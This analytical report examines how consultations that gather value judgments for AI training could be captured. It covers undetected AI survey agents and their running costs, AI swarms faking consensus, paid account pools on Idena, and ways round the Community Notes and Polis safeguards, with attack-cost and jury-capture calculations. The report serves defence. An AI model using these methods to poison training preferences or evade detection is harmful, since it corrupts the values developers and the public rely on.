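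The platform figures are inexact counts of AI agents. Some people may have failed because they pasted text or looked up answers, and the tests may have missed better agents. The difference between Prolific and the people tested in person was not statistically significant. A study that Prolific funded found even less contamination. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. But the study used participants with good records, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot test Prolific's detection tool. Both studies found that contamination depends heavily on the platform.

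The undetected agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent could not make money from surveys, but someone trying to change an AI model's values would not need to. In the Collective Constitutional AI trial, a block of somewhat more than 50 typical participants could have removed a well-supported principle. Fifty runs of this agent would cost about $310, if the attacker already had 50 accounts that the panel company would select.

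Accounts are therefore probably the larger obstacle, and people trade those too. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs.

The format of a consultation also affects how easily investigators can detect fake participants. Most Polis participants only click to vote, so a typing test would have little to measure. A moral graph interview requires typed answers, which would give investigators more data to examine.

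### The warning about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that groups of AI agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. The agents would keep lasting identities, vary what they write and adapt to people's reactions while pursuing a shared goal. The article is a Policy Forum in *Science*, a format for policy argument, and does not measure how often this happens. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which considers Mali and Ethiopia, also treats the full capabilities of such swarms as still emerging.

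Schroeder and colleagues use "synthetic consensus" broadly to mean the illusion that everyone is saying the same thing. This illusion could affect a consultation even if no AI agents took part, because participants might see it on social media for weeks beforehand and sincerely change their views. An entry check would not prevent this. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* lists the remedies in Schroeder and colleagues' article, which include searching for statistically unlikely coordination, simulating attacks on platforms and letting people prove they are human without giving up their privacy.

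### Real people acting on instruction

Even a perfect test of whether participants are human would let in people controlled by someone else. Ohlhaver and colleagues studied this problem on Idena, a blockchain network launched in 2019 to give each person one vote and one share of its rewards.

Idena's members logged in at the same time every one to three weeks and solved six picture puzzles in two minutes. Since everyone took the test at once, hardly anyone could pass it for more than two accounts. During the period of the study, bots did not succeed in creating fake accounts. (Newer models might do better at the puzzles.)

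The network also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each account's earnings, and anyone with the account's secret key could close the account and take the locked money. A buyer could not tell whether the seller had kept a copy of the key.

Operators got round this by paying people to keep taking the test. They recruited people in low-wage countries, paid them in local currency and controlled the keys to their accounts. Some recruits never knew the keys existed. The median reward was $14 a session, while the median wage was about $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. An operator who paid a Russian recruit for a full hour could keep almost $12. One Russian operator admitted in 2020 to having more than 500 recruits.

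In March 2021, Idena tried to bring these pools into the open by letting an operator register many accounts under one node, a computer that helps run the network. The pool would still collect rewards for every account but would have only one vote. Ohlhaver and colleagues give the operator's profit as

before: a × (c + m − t − n)

after: a × (c + m − t) − n

where *a* is the number of accounts, *c* and *m* are the rewards per account for passing the test and helping to run the network, *t* is the cost of a person's time and *n* is the cost of a node. An operator with 500 accounts saved the cost of 499 nodes, so registration made pools visible but also more profitable.

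By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards. They made up less than 0.6% of the network's distinct entities, counting pools with financial ties as one entity. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts.

The evidence that operators controlled the accounts is strong but partly indirect. Accounts in the same pool acted at the same moment or in sequence and sent their earnings to the operator. Operators with about 14% of all accounts confirmed that they paid people. The public record can't show what each recruit understood, and Ohlhaver and colleagues accept that some may have knowingly handed over their keys for convenience. Two of the three researchers hold Idena's currency, and one of them founded the network. The 40% figure covers only the 31 largest pools, so the true share may be higher.

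The one-vote rule protected Idena's decisions. Pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of accounts but only 2.4% of votes, while people outside pools had 27% of accounts and 89% of votes. But operators declared their pools because they cared more about money than votes. In a consultation on AI values, an attacker wants the votes and so would have no reason to declare a pool.

Ohlhaver and colleagues sketch two further remedies: a form of bridging, and peer prediction, which scores people's reports by comparing them with other people's. They hope that together these would limit any one bloc's influence and encourage participants to seek out people outside their bloc, which would make participants harder to control.

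Neither remedy removes the problem. An operator could tell half of the recruits to vote like one camp and half like its rival, as the simulated accounts did on Community Notes. Recruits who gave the same rehearsed answers could also predict one another well. Letting people cancel and reissue their credentials might help more, because recruits could take back accounts that an operator had paid for, but they would have to know what they had given away and want it back.

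### Whom would an identity check turn away?

Supporters of strong checks can argue that weak ones hurt minorities most, because an attacker needs fewer fake accounts to swing a small group than a large one, as in the example of the 100 parents. Better voting rules can't replace the check, since usable rules are rarely false-name-proof. Detection may also get harder. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that operators can learn from every published test which behaviour to hide. They favour physical evidence, such as video, eye-tracking and biometrics, which they expect to stay expensive to fake.

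They also state the main objection, that "every increment of verification is an increment of surveillance". They think the people most likely to refuse biometric checks include undocumented workers, political minorities and anyone else with a reason to avoid a registry. A dissident would have to trust the organiser and anyone who might later obtain the records. The organiser would see who had been verified but not who had left. Weighting can't restore a group's views if none of its members took part.

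Poor people face a different risk. On Idena, they could pass the check, but many then lost control of their accounts to someone with more money. A stricter identity check would not have given them back their votes.

There seems to be no published measure of how many people abandon a consultation on values when it asks for identification, or of how this differs between groups. The difference could matter a great deal, because a check changes a group's share of participants only if that group drops out at a different rate from everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people would take part without a check, including 100 migrants, and a passport check drives away 60% of the migrants and 10% of everyone else. The migrants' share falls from 10% to 4.7%. An attacker would have to add 1,125 fake accounts to the original 1,000 participants to dilute the migrants' share as much.

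Until someone measures this, random selection with payment and reminders looks like a better starting point than a passport check on an open website. It makes fake accounts nearly useless, and the organiser can store names and addresses separately from votes. The organiser would still need another way to reach people without a fixed address.

Privacy-preserving credentials are a compromise meant to let people prove that they hold one valid credential without revealing who they are. But someone still has to issue the credential, and people who fear a registry may refuse to get one. If the system also prevents anyone from linking a person's votes to one another, investigators would not see the kind of pattern that exposed Idena's operators.

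## What defences have Community Notes and Polis tried, and what did they achieve?

Neither Community Notes nor Polis checks identities strictly, so most of their defences deal with accounts that have already joined. X searches the ratings for suspicious patterns and holds back notes whose support looks doubtful. Polis leaves more to the convener, who decides whom to invite, which statements to accept and what to do with the result. The evidence for these defences is mostly arguments and simulations, because nobody seems to have published a field test of how many attacks any of them stopped.

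### Raters who move together

Real users can also coordinate their ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached Helpful status in about three hours. The operator of the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note Not Helpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. Researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and a second one. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked, since three in ten of the displayed notes that Chuai and colleagues followed later disappeared, most without a known campaign against them.

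X's main defence against such groups is to look for contributors whose ratings match more often than chance would explain. In May 2025 it extended the search to links between note writers and raters. According to X's statement, quoted in BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025), ratings with "anomalous correlations" no longer help a note reach Helpful status. Selvam and colleagues explain that X may drop the suspicious ratings entirely, or recompute the scores without them and look for notes whose scores change a lot. Social Media Today reported that X would treat coordinated ratings, for or against a note, as if they came from one user, but in its statement X promised only to stop coordinated support.

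The search has much less evidence when accounts act together only once than when an attacker reuses them. It could also catch honest people who share an interest. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, found that raters repeatedly return to notes on posts by the same people. On their fitted curve, the number of different post authors whose notes a rater rates levels off at about 430, compared with 970 if raters had chosen posts at random. Two people who follow the same politicians will therefore rate many of the same notes, often in the same way. There seem to be no published figures on how many honest ratings X discards.

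### Scores without the busiest raters

X also recomputes each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the new score is below a set level, the note needs more ratings before X displays it. This makes it harder for a few people to decide many notes, and accounts that an attacker keeps reusing will eventually fall into the excluded group.

Nudo and colleagues came close to testing this by rerunning X's published code without the busiest raters. They used X's data up to December 2025, which covered about 1.3 million raters and 184 million ratings. A fifth of raters had supplied about 80% of the ratings, and the most active tenth were also the most politically polarised.

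With all ratings included, 152,565 notes had Helpful status. When the researchers removed the 1,000 busiest raters, slightly under 0.1% of the total, the number fell to 144,503. The overlap between the two sets, measured as the notes in both divided by the notes in either, was 92.3%. These figures imply that about 10,000 notes lost Helpful status and about 1,900 gained it. Removing 10,000 raters, still less than 1% of the total, cut the overlap to 86.6%.

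So the outcome for a fair number of notes depends on a very small group, which is a good reason to have the rule. But the experiment doesn't measure the rule's effect. X's version can only hold notes back, so it would not display the 1,900. Nudo and colleagues also reopened old notes whose status X normally locks. And a note that fails without its busiest raters may still be good, because they supply much of the evidence about every note, whether or not they are biased.

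### Minimums, delays and polarised notes

A note needs at least four Helpful ratings from each half of the viewpoint scale, and sometimes more. This stops a group whose accounts are all in one camp. It does little against forged agreement. In the earlier example of a one-sided note, it only raised the number of fake ratings needed from three to four.

The minimum can delay honest notes when few raters come from one side. If only one in twenty of a note's raters is from the left, the note will need about 80 raters to get four from the left, even if they all approve. If the left barely takes part, the note may never appear.

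X also makes a provisionally helpful note wait while more ratings come in. Without this wait, a note can pass the threshold on a lucky or organised set of early ratings and then publicly lose its status. An earlier scoring change, in 2023, had a similar purpose. Social Media Today reported that X said it would display fewer notes, but that they would be more likely to stay up.

Delay matters more on social media than in most consultations. The R Street Institute found that notes that reached a clear verdict took a median of about six hours to do so. Nudo and colleagues cite research that puts the average delay before publication at over 24 hours, though slow notes probably raise that average. They also note that people see most posts within about 72 hours. Extra checking therefore leaves less time for a correction to help.

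R Street Institute describes a further gate, which appears in the data as FIRM_REJECT. It holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised along political lines, even if dozens of people have rated them and most approved. Such a note stays in "Needs More Ratings", so support from the other side can still release it. The ordinary score already penalises one-sided support, so it is hard to tell how much the gate adds. The gate may also give early raters extra influence, because a rush of partisan ratings could hold a note back until enough people from the other side rate it.

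All these conditions could discourage the people who write notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) presents evidence that getting notes published encourages writers to keep contributing. A safeguard that blocks good notes along with bad ones may therefore lead to fewer good notes later.

### Asking a sample of raters

Selvam and colleagues considered several defences that X could have adopted, looking for one that would make attacks expensive without slowing everyone else down. Stricter phone checks would exclude some genuine contributors, and tests to block bots would slow down the rest. Raising the threshold for displaying a note would delay good notes. Adding dimensions to the viewpoint scale might lead the algorithm to reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or tone.

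They settled on population-sample filtering, which X has deployed. It works as follows:

1. X asks some contributors to rate a note, through a notification or a feed called "Needs Your Help". Everyone else can still rate it.
2. The algorithm scores the note from all its ratings.
3. It scores the note again from only the ratings that X asked for.
4. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, X does not display the note.

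An attacker can choose which notes to rate but not which notes X asks about. The earlier note had 68 Helpful ratings, all from raters at 0.5, and a score of 0.28. Four fake accounts at −0.5 would raise it to 0.44, enough for display. If X had asked for half of the genuine ratings and none of the fake ones, and the algorithm's penalties shrink in proportion to the sample, the second score would still be 0.28 and the gap would expose the attack. But if X had happened to ask two of the four fake accounts as well, both scores would be 0.44 and the comparison would miss the attack.

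The claim that attackers would need 100 times as many accounts comes from the cost model that produced the $30.50 estimate. If X asks a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, an attacker needs, on average, about 100 accounts for each rating that counts. Ten such ratings would take about 1,000 accounts instead of ten, raising the cost to about $3,000. With 1,000 accounts, the attacker would have only about a 54% chance of X asking at least ten of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take nearly 1,600 accounts.

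This calculation uses an illustrative sampling rate, and X's real requests are not random. According to X's 2024 documentation, the alerts and the feed favour notes on posts that are likely to be widely seen, and contributors can change how often they receive alerts. An operator could presumably choose the highest frequency for every account.

Fake accounts would also be more likely to answer than genuine contributors. Suppose X asked 1% of 1.3 million contributors, or 13,000 people, and 68 genuine contributors replied. If ten fake accounts in the sample all replied too, they would supply 13% of the answers despite making up less than 0.1% of the people asked. The fewer genuine contributors reply, the less the sample protects a note.

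Selvam and colleagues report no field results for the filter, such as how many notes it blocked or how many of those were under attack. The co-authors who work on Community Notes may be able to find out. The best evidence would come from having people who knew nothing about the ratings compare blocked notes with similar notes that X displayed.

Most of X's safeguards can stop a forged note, but they can't restore a good note that a hostile group has pushed below the threshold. The minimum from each side, the check on the busiest raters, the delay, the polarisation gate and the sample filter each add a condition that a note must meet before X displays it. Dropping coordinated ratings could restore a good note, if X drops coordinated Not Helpful ratings too.

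Truong and colleagues suggest that X could counter suppression by filtering out raters who undervalue the notes it publishes, instead of judging raters by how often their ratings match the outcome. They also suggest watching for a sudden drop in the number of one side's notes being displayed, which requires someone to decide which side each note belongs to. The algorithm's own estimates of how notes lean were often inaccurate in the simulations, so they call for an outside check.

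### What Polis leaves to the convener

Polis depends heavily on who receives the link to a conversation. @agoracitizen.network argues that fake identities prevent Polis from growing beyond the trusted communities that receive these links. A private link keeps strangers out until someone forwards it, but an invited person can still vote twice by clearing a cookie.

A convener who holds a membership list can give each member an identifier and accept one set of votes for each. This would stop someone from voting again on a second device, but the result would be only as trustworthy as the list. The identifiers would also let the convener connect votes to names, which could discourage honest voting on a sensitive question.

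Recruiting a sample of participants, as the Collective Constitutional AI trial did, gives stronger protection. Nobody has reported an attack on that trial, but there seems to have been little reason to attack it. A convener also has to pay for a panel, and people outside it can't add statements it overlooked.

Moderation removes statements but not votes, so it would not stop the block of 20 accounts in the earlier example from sinking a popular statement. @agoracitizen.network adds that the person who starts a conversation has all the power to moderate it and could censor opinions they dislike. It plans to combine Polis's algorithm with more transparent moderation and a login that resists fake identities. It runs a rival platform, so it has an interest in stressing these weaknesses, but both follow from how Polis works.

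Publishing the votes lets outsiders check for a suspicious block. They could remove the 20 accounts and see the statement's score recover. But they may not be able to tell from the votes alone whether the block was a sincere minority, and Gelauff found that outsiders can't always reproduce the reported opinion groups.

Taiwan's use of Polis limits what an attacker can gain, because organisers there have used the results to set an agenda for later discussions rather than to decide the issue. If a coordinated bloc pushed a popular statement down the ranking, a taxi driver or an official could still raise it in those discussions, and someone would have to defend any proposal that fake accounts had pushed up.

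An advisory process offers limited protection. A subject that never reaches the agenda may not be discussed, and a lobby that failed to sway the votes can still try to persuade the officials. Participants may also lose interest if their votes bind nobody. Still, an advisory process gives people a chance to notice a strange result before it takes effect, which no scoring formula can do. No published study seems to have measured how much this helps by comparing advisory and binding consultations.

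### Open code and data

X says it publishes the Community Notes algorithm and data so that anyone can audit them. Outside researchers have audited them repeatedly, and X deployed the sample filter in response to a weakness that Selvam and colleagues found.

Meta and TikTok have similar programmes. A submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that Meta had apparently admitted more than 250,000 contributors and that TikTok counted 80,000 eligible users. Neither company publishes the contributor data that researchers would need to check how many take part, so outsiders would struggle to learn whether either system shares the weaknesses found on X.

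Open data have also let independent researchers develop fixes. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes an algorithm that gives each rater an extra number that should be low for unreliable raters. To test it, the researchers took 172,780 people with at least 50 ratings each and replaced the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 of them. A third of these simulated attackers voted by ideology, a third at random, and a third always voted Helpful.

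A randomly chosen honest rater scored higher on the new number than a randomly chosen attacker at least 95% of the time, even when attackers made up more than half of the active raters. With 1,000 attackers, honest raters averaged 1.00 and attackers averaged 0.48. But these attackers did not coordinate, and they misbehaved throughout their rating histories. An account that rates honestly for months and then lies about one note would be much harder to detect this way.

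A fix won't necessarily be adopted once someone finds it. In a 2024 copy of its code repository, X said it was more likely to accept outside changes to the documentation than to the scoring program, though it was looking for ways to make contributions to the core algorithm easier. Researchers also can't fully reproduce the live system from the published code. Nudo and colleagues say the gaps include the timing of updates and possible undocumented rules.

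The same openness helps attackers, who can estimate where the algorithm places each rater and note, and study the detection code to learn which patterns X looks for. Preparing the text of every note for a prediction model would cost at most $20, and one provider's free allowance would cover it. X's terms forbid training outside models on the notes, but that is unlikely to deter someone already planning to break the rules. The 48-hour delay before X publishes ratings is only a small obstacle, since the simulated accounts performed well enough without recent scores.

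Selvam and colleagues conclude that X can't make this part of an attack meaningfully harder without giving up some of its transparency. But even secrecy would probably not make it much harder, because the viewpoint scale mostly follows politics, and an attacker who wants an account to look left-wing or right-wing could make a good guess from the notes themselves. Secrecy would hinder researchers far more, because they need complete data to tell a coordinated campaign from an ordinary disagreement. On the present evidence, openness seems to help defenders more than attackers.

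No published study seems to have tested Community Notes' correlated-rater detection, minimum from each side, settling delay or polarisation gate against attackers. The same is true of Polis's restricted invitations, participant identifiers and advisory use. Some evidence supports the other defences, but most of it is indirect.

| Defence | Threat | Evidence of effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
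| **Community Notes** | | | |
| Correlated-rater detection | Accounts that repeatedly rate together | Argument only | May discard honest ratings from people with shared interests |
| Score without the busiest 0.1% | A few people, or reused accounts, deciding many notes | Simulation of a similar change by Nudo and colleagues | Holds back notes that depend on dedicated volunteers |
| Four Helpful ratings from each side | Support from one camp only | Argument only; accounts built on both sides can meet it | Delays notes where one side has few raters |
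| Settling delay | Lucky or organised early ratings | Argument only | Corrections arrive later |
| Polarisation gate | Early support from one camp | Argument only | An early partisan rush may hold up a sound note |
| Population-sample filtering | Accounts that choose their target | Cost model; no field result | Blocks a note when requested and voluntary ratings differ for innocent reasons |
| Open code and data | Hidden flaws and unnoticed campaigns | Field: outside studies found flaws, and X deployed a response | Attackers can estimate scores and study the safeguards |
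| **Polis** | | | |
| Restricted invitations | Outsiders joining in large numbers | Argument only | Excludes people who never receive the link |
| Participant identifiers | One person voting repeatedly | Argument only | Can connect votes to names |
| Statement moderation | Spam and floods of statements | Field data on what conveners reject; no test against attackers | The convener can suppress opinions |
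| Recruited sample | Organised outsiders and fake accounts | Field use in one AI trial, with no known attack | Costs money and shuts out volunteers |
| Published votes | Hidden blocks and biased operators | Field: outsiders have reanalysed conversations, but not to expose an attack | May reveal how individuals voted |
| Advisory use | Any distortion of the result | Argument only | Participants' votes bind nobody |

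## Do those defences carry over to value judgments for AI training?

Some of these defences would protect a consultation on AI values, but those that detect suspicious voting histories would do little when each person takes part only once. A consultation has an advantage over a social network, because its operator can decide who judges what.

### Five differences between the settings

Community Notes raters had given roughly 140 ratings each in the data Nudo and colleagues studied, while the moral graph trial asked each participant to judge three stories. If each participant received three comparisons at random from a pool of 100, only about 9% of pairs of participants would have even one in common, so matching their answers would reveal almost nothing. Participants in the Collective Constitutional AI trial averaged 38 votes, and two of them would have shared about five statements if Polis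 had chosen statements at random. That might expose a large block, but two strangers can easily agree on five popular statements. X's search works best against accounts that an attacker reuses, and an attacker targeting a single consultation may never need to reuse them.

The second difference is that a rater can check a factual note against its sources. Li and colleagues suggest helping raters by having one AI system attack a note, looking for misrepresented evidence, while another defends it. The same kind of debate could test factual claims behind a value, such as whether calm listening makes a child more cooperative, but it could not settle how much cooperation matters compared with the child's independence. An investigator can therefore show that a note is false without knowing who voted for it, but someone investigating a captured value can examine only the process that produced it.

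For the same reason, a developer should not copy X's filter, which drops raters who often disagree with the outcome. Frequent disagreement may be a sign of carelessness or dishonesty when the question is factual, but on questions of value it may just mean that the rater belongs to a minority.

Mistakes are also harder to undo in training than on X. X can withdraw a note as soon as its score falls. A developer who discovers a captured value after training has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and going back discards whatever the newer model did better. Before training, however, the developer could spend weeks checking a consultation, which leaves time for delays and recounts that would be too slow for X.

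One value can also shape far more conversations than one note. Getting past X's sample filter might cost about $3,000, which would deter many people who care about a single post. But if the same sum bought a principle that affected a million conversations, the attacker would pay only about 0.3 cents per conversation. A defence that works by raising the cost of an attack therefore has to raise it much further for AI training.

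Finally, the operator of a consultation can assign questions to contributors, while X lets contributors choose which notes to rate. Selvam and colleagues considered allowing only a random subset of users to vote on each note, but X adopted a milder version that accepts everyone's ratings, to avoid reducing the number of ratings. A consultation can restrict each comparison to a random subset, because people excluded from one comparison can judge another.

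### Twenty judges drawn at random

Suppose an operator draws 20 people at random from a large pool to decide which of two values is wiser, and a side needs 11 votes to win. If *a* is the attackers' share of the pool and *h* is the share of honest people who happen to agree with them, each judge votes for the attackers' side with probability

p = a + (1 − a) × h

That side then wins with probability

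Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed from k = 11 to k = 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 20.

| Attackers' share of the pool | All honest people oppose them | Honest people oppose them 60 to 40 | Honest people split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 1% | about 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.0000007 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.0006 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
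| 40% | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Random assignment protects a clear majority very well. If people could choose what to judge, 21 fake accounts could outvote 20 honest judges who all agreed. Random assignment scatters those accounts across all the comparisons. An attacker would need 250 accounts to make up 20% of a pool that includes 1,000 honest people, and even then would almost never win a comparison if all the honest judges voted the other way.

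Contested questions remain exposed. When honest people split evenly, a 20% attacker raises its side's chance of winning from 0.41 to 0.76. (The starting figure is below 0.5 because the judges tie 10 to 10 about 18% of the time.) Drawing more judges makes this worse. With 200 judges and 101 votes needed, the same attacker would win more than 99% of the time, because a larger sample reflects the pool more accurately, including the attackers in it. Attackers and their honest allies form a majority of the pool once

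a > (0.5 − h) / (1 − h)

This threshold is 50% if none of the honest people agree with the attackers, 17% if 40% of them do, and 9% if 45% do. People rarely hold consultations on questions where everyone already agrees, so the lower thresholds matter more in practice.

Blocking is also easier than winning if the rule requires near-agreement. Under the illustrative rule used earlier for the moral graph, the system drops an arrow if a quarter of its judges want it reversed, so five of 20 judges can veto it. Even if every honest participant supports the arrow, an attacker who controls 10% of participants would block it 4% of the time, and one who controls 20% would block it 37% of the time. A larger sample does help here, since with 100 judges the 20% attacker's chance falls to 13%.

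These figures assume that nobody can escape an assignment, but an attacker who can leave and register again gets a new one. Low response rates also help attackers. If attackers always answer and only one in four honest people does, attackers who make up 5% of the pool cast 17% of the votes.

An operator or a language model would also have to choose a short list of comparisons, because there are too many to test them all. The 85 cards in the moral graph trial could form 3,570 pairs, and collecting 20 judgments on each pair would take 23,800 participants if each judged three stories. Random assignment would not prevent bias in choosing the short list.

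### Limits on one person's influence

Another approach limits how far any one person can move a score. Tournesol, an open platform for comparing YouTube videos, combines such limits with rules on who can join. Contributors use a slider to say which of two videos should be recommended more widely, and by how much. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, argue that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". They hope the platform's database will make recommendation, moderation and conversational algorithms safer.

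Tournesol's algorithm aims for Byzantine resilience, meaning its results stay reliable even if a minority of contributors behave in arbitrary or hostile ways. It also aims to be approximately strategyproof, on the principle of "one contributor, one unit force". But Hoang and colleagues accept that no algorithm can protect against a majority of malicious sources, so Tournesol also checks who joins. It trusts email addresses from domains where someone is unlikely to create many fake accounts, such as those of a Swiss university and the World Health Organization. Members can also vouch for one another. Hoang and colleagues admit that the email rule excludes most potential contributors and still can't guarantee that there are no fake accounts.

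*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines limited influence. A rule is *L*-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter's input changes no score by more than *L*, which the designer sets. *F* attackers can then move a score by at most *F* × *L*. Ordinary means and medians don't meet this definition, because an item that only one person has scored gets whatever score that person chose.

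Their alternative to the median picks the score *z* that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − θ_n|

where θ_n is voter *n*'s score. The second term on its own would give the median. The first pulls the result towards zero, and each voter can overcome only a little of that pull. Suppose *L* is 0.1 and an attacker gives a score of 10 to a value that nobody else has scored. The median would be 10, but this rule gives 0.1, and the attacker would need 100 accounts to reach 10. Honest voters face the same pull, so if only five people score a value and all give it 1, the result is 0.5.

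The full method, Mehestan, also accounts for differences in how people use rating scales. It rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, compares people who scored the same items to find a common scale, and then applies the modified median to each item. Tournesol later adopted a version of it.

The guarantee requires a lot of participation. Allouah and colleagues prove that, if any two voters have enough items in common for comparison, Mehestan recovers a unanimous set of preferences once the number of people scoring each item exceeds

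(8 / L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)²

The gaps are the differences between the items' true scores, leaving out ties. If four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and *L* is 0.1, each item needs more than 1,280 scores. Halving *L* doubles that number. The Collective Constitutional AI trial collected about 139 votes per statement.

Fewer scores may be enough in practice. In Allouah and colleagues' simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, a limit of 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and made the method more tolerant of attackers. But the simulated attackers all submitted the same random scores and did not target particular items. Mehestan also did worse than a simpler method when each voter scored very few items, because it found too few voters to compare.

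Limiting how far one account can move a score does not protect a close decision. Suppose 50 people score a principle at +1 and 50 at −1, for a result of 0. One fake account at −1 lowers it to −0.1. This hardly matters if the developer uses the score as a weight in training. But if the developer admits only principles that score at least zero, that one account has removed the principle. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no rule with such a limit can always recover a view that only a majority of active voters share.

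The limit would have to cover every step of the process. PageRank has no such limit, and in the earlier four-card example one dissenting vote almost tripled a card's score. An operator could reduce this effect by making an arrow pass on less score when few people have judged that arrow. In Polis, the limit would have to cover the grouping step, where a small block of accounts can gain most of its influence.

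There is little field evidence for these methods. Tournesol's Firefox extension has about 1,700 users, so the platform may never have been worth a serious attack. No one seems to have published measurements of how its safeguards performed against one.

### Public challenges and repeated samples

A developer could also publish the winning values and the votes behind them several weeks before training, and invite challenges. In the Collective Constitutional AI trial, a critic might have caught the ambiguity in the principle about replies "without filter".

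An organised group could also use the challenge period to attack values it dislikes. If every challenge could remove a value, any group would have a veto. A safer rule would accept only challenges that identify a flaw in the process or an ambiguity in the wording, and would send disputed values to a new random sample of people. Someone would still have to decide which challenges qualify, and that person should not work for the developer.

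Repeating a vote helps only if the samples come from separate pools. Suppose honest people split evenly and the operator runs three votes with 20 judges each, choosing the side that wins at least two. Without attackers, each side would be chosen 37% of the time. If attackers make up 20% of a single pool that supplies all three samples, their side is chosen 85% of the time, more often than with a single vote. If three recruiters each supply a separate pool and attackers make up 20% of only one, their side is chosen 54% of the time.

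Comparing the samples could also reveal the infiltrated pool, but 20 judges are too few. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% support, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 385 people in each sample. A developer could afford to recruit that many for a few contested principles, but probably not for every arrow in a moral graph.

No published study seems to have tested a challenge period or repeated samples on a target for AI training.

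### Which defences carry over?

The verdicts in this table are this report's own assessment, not published findings. "Yes" means a defence carries over, "Changes" means it carries over with changes, and "No" means it does not. The last column covers the case where the reward comes from ratings on an existing platform, as in Li and colleagues' proposal, but the ratings are about values.

| Defence | Moral graph | Polis-derived constitution | Bridging reward |
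|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated-rater detection | No: three judgments per person leave too little to compare | Changes: it needs more votes per person to expose small blocks | Yes: regular raters build up long histories |
| Score without the busiest raters | No: everyone judges the same number of stories | Changes: a fixed number of votes per person is simpler | Yes: a small minority supplies most ratings |
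| Filter on raters who disagree with results | No: it would penalise minority values | No: it would penalise minority values | No: it would penalise minority values |
| Support from each side, including the polarisation gate | Changes: the operator must record which camp each judge belongs to | Changes: the score already rewards this, but needs a minimum number of votes per group | Changes: the minimum must count real ratings, not predicted ones |
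| Settling delay | Yes: nobody needs the result within hours | Yes: voting can continue until groups and scores settle | Changes: the developer must hold back new ratings before each training run |
| Random sampling of judges | Changes: random stories must replace stories matched to a person's own value | Changes: each person must get a fixed, random set of statements | Yes: the developer can compare requested ratings with voluntary ones |
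| Open code and data | Changes: interviews can identify people, so the operator must edit them | Yes: outsiders can recompute scores from anonymous votes | Changes: outsiders also need the reward model to see what it learned |
| Private links and participant identifiers | Yes: they limit each invited person to one interview | Yes: they limit each invited person to one set of votes | No: an open platform has no membership list |
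| Moderation | Changes: someone must also review the stories and merged cards | Yes: moderators can remove spam and duplicates | No: training produces too many answers for people to review |
| Recruited sample | Yes: the 2023 trial used one | Yes: the 2023 trial used one | Changes: a panel can rate only a small share of the answers |
| Advisory use | Changes: reviewers must check each card's context as well as its text | Yes: reviewers can read every principle before training | No: the scores go straight into training |

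The Polis-derived constitution does best largely because it is short enough for a reviewer to read all 75 principles in an afternoon and ask who wanted each one. Giving participants in the 2023 trial a random, fixed set of statements would also have prevented a small bloc of voters from continuing to vote until it reached a principle it wanted to remove.

A bridging reward keeps the defences that rely on long rating histories but loses most of the points where a person could stop a bad result. Developers who use one for value judgments would need to add a point for human review, for instance by having a separate random panel compare the model's answers before and after training.

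### The case for closed panels

There is a good case for limiting consultations to recruited panels, which shut out organised volunteers and most fake accounts without sophisticated scoring. Panels can also measure opinion accurately enough for many purposes, since a random sample of 1,000 people can usually estimate support for a principle to within about three percentage points. If a hundred thousand volunteers came mostly from organised groups, as in the earlier example of the town and its church, their votes could give a worse estimate, and opening the vote to them would add risk but little information.

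This argument is persuasive for a short list of broad principles, but panels struggle to cover many specific comparisons. If 1,000 people each judge three stories, they can supply 20 judgments on each of 150 comparisons. Covering 10,000 comparisons at the same rate would take almost 67,000 people. Open websites can reach that many. The French public website compar:IA, where people compare answers from AI models, reports more than 300,000 users in France since October 2024, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2025). But its users can enter any prompt, so the site lacks the protection that assigned questions provide.

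Panels can also miss small groups. If one person in 1,000 belongs to a particular religious community, a random panel of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including no one from that community. If the panel included one member, that person's vote would be weak evidence of what the others think. People outside the panel can't propose a value that everyone on it overlooked.

A panel's most serious weakness is that it doesn't protect against its operator. Even if the developer publishes the votes, outsiders who want to ask different questions have to pay for their own panel. Tournesol, by contrast, lets anyone download its public comparisons and build on them without the operator's permission.

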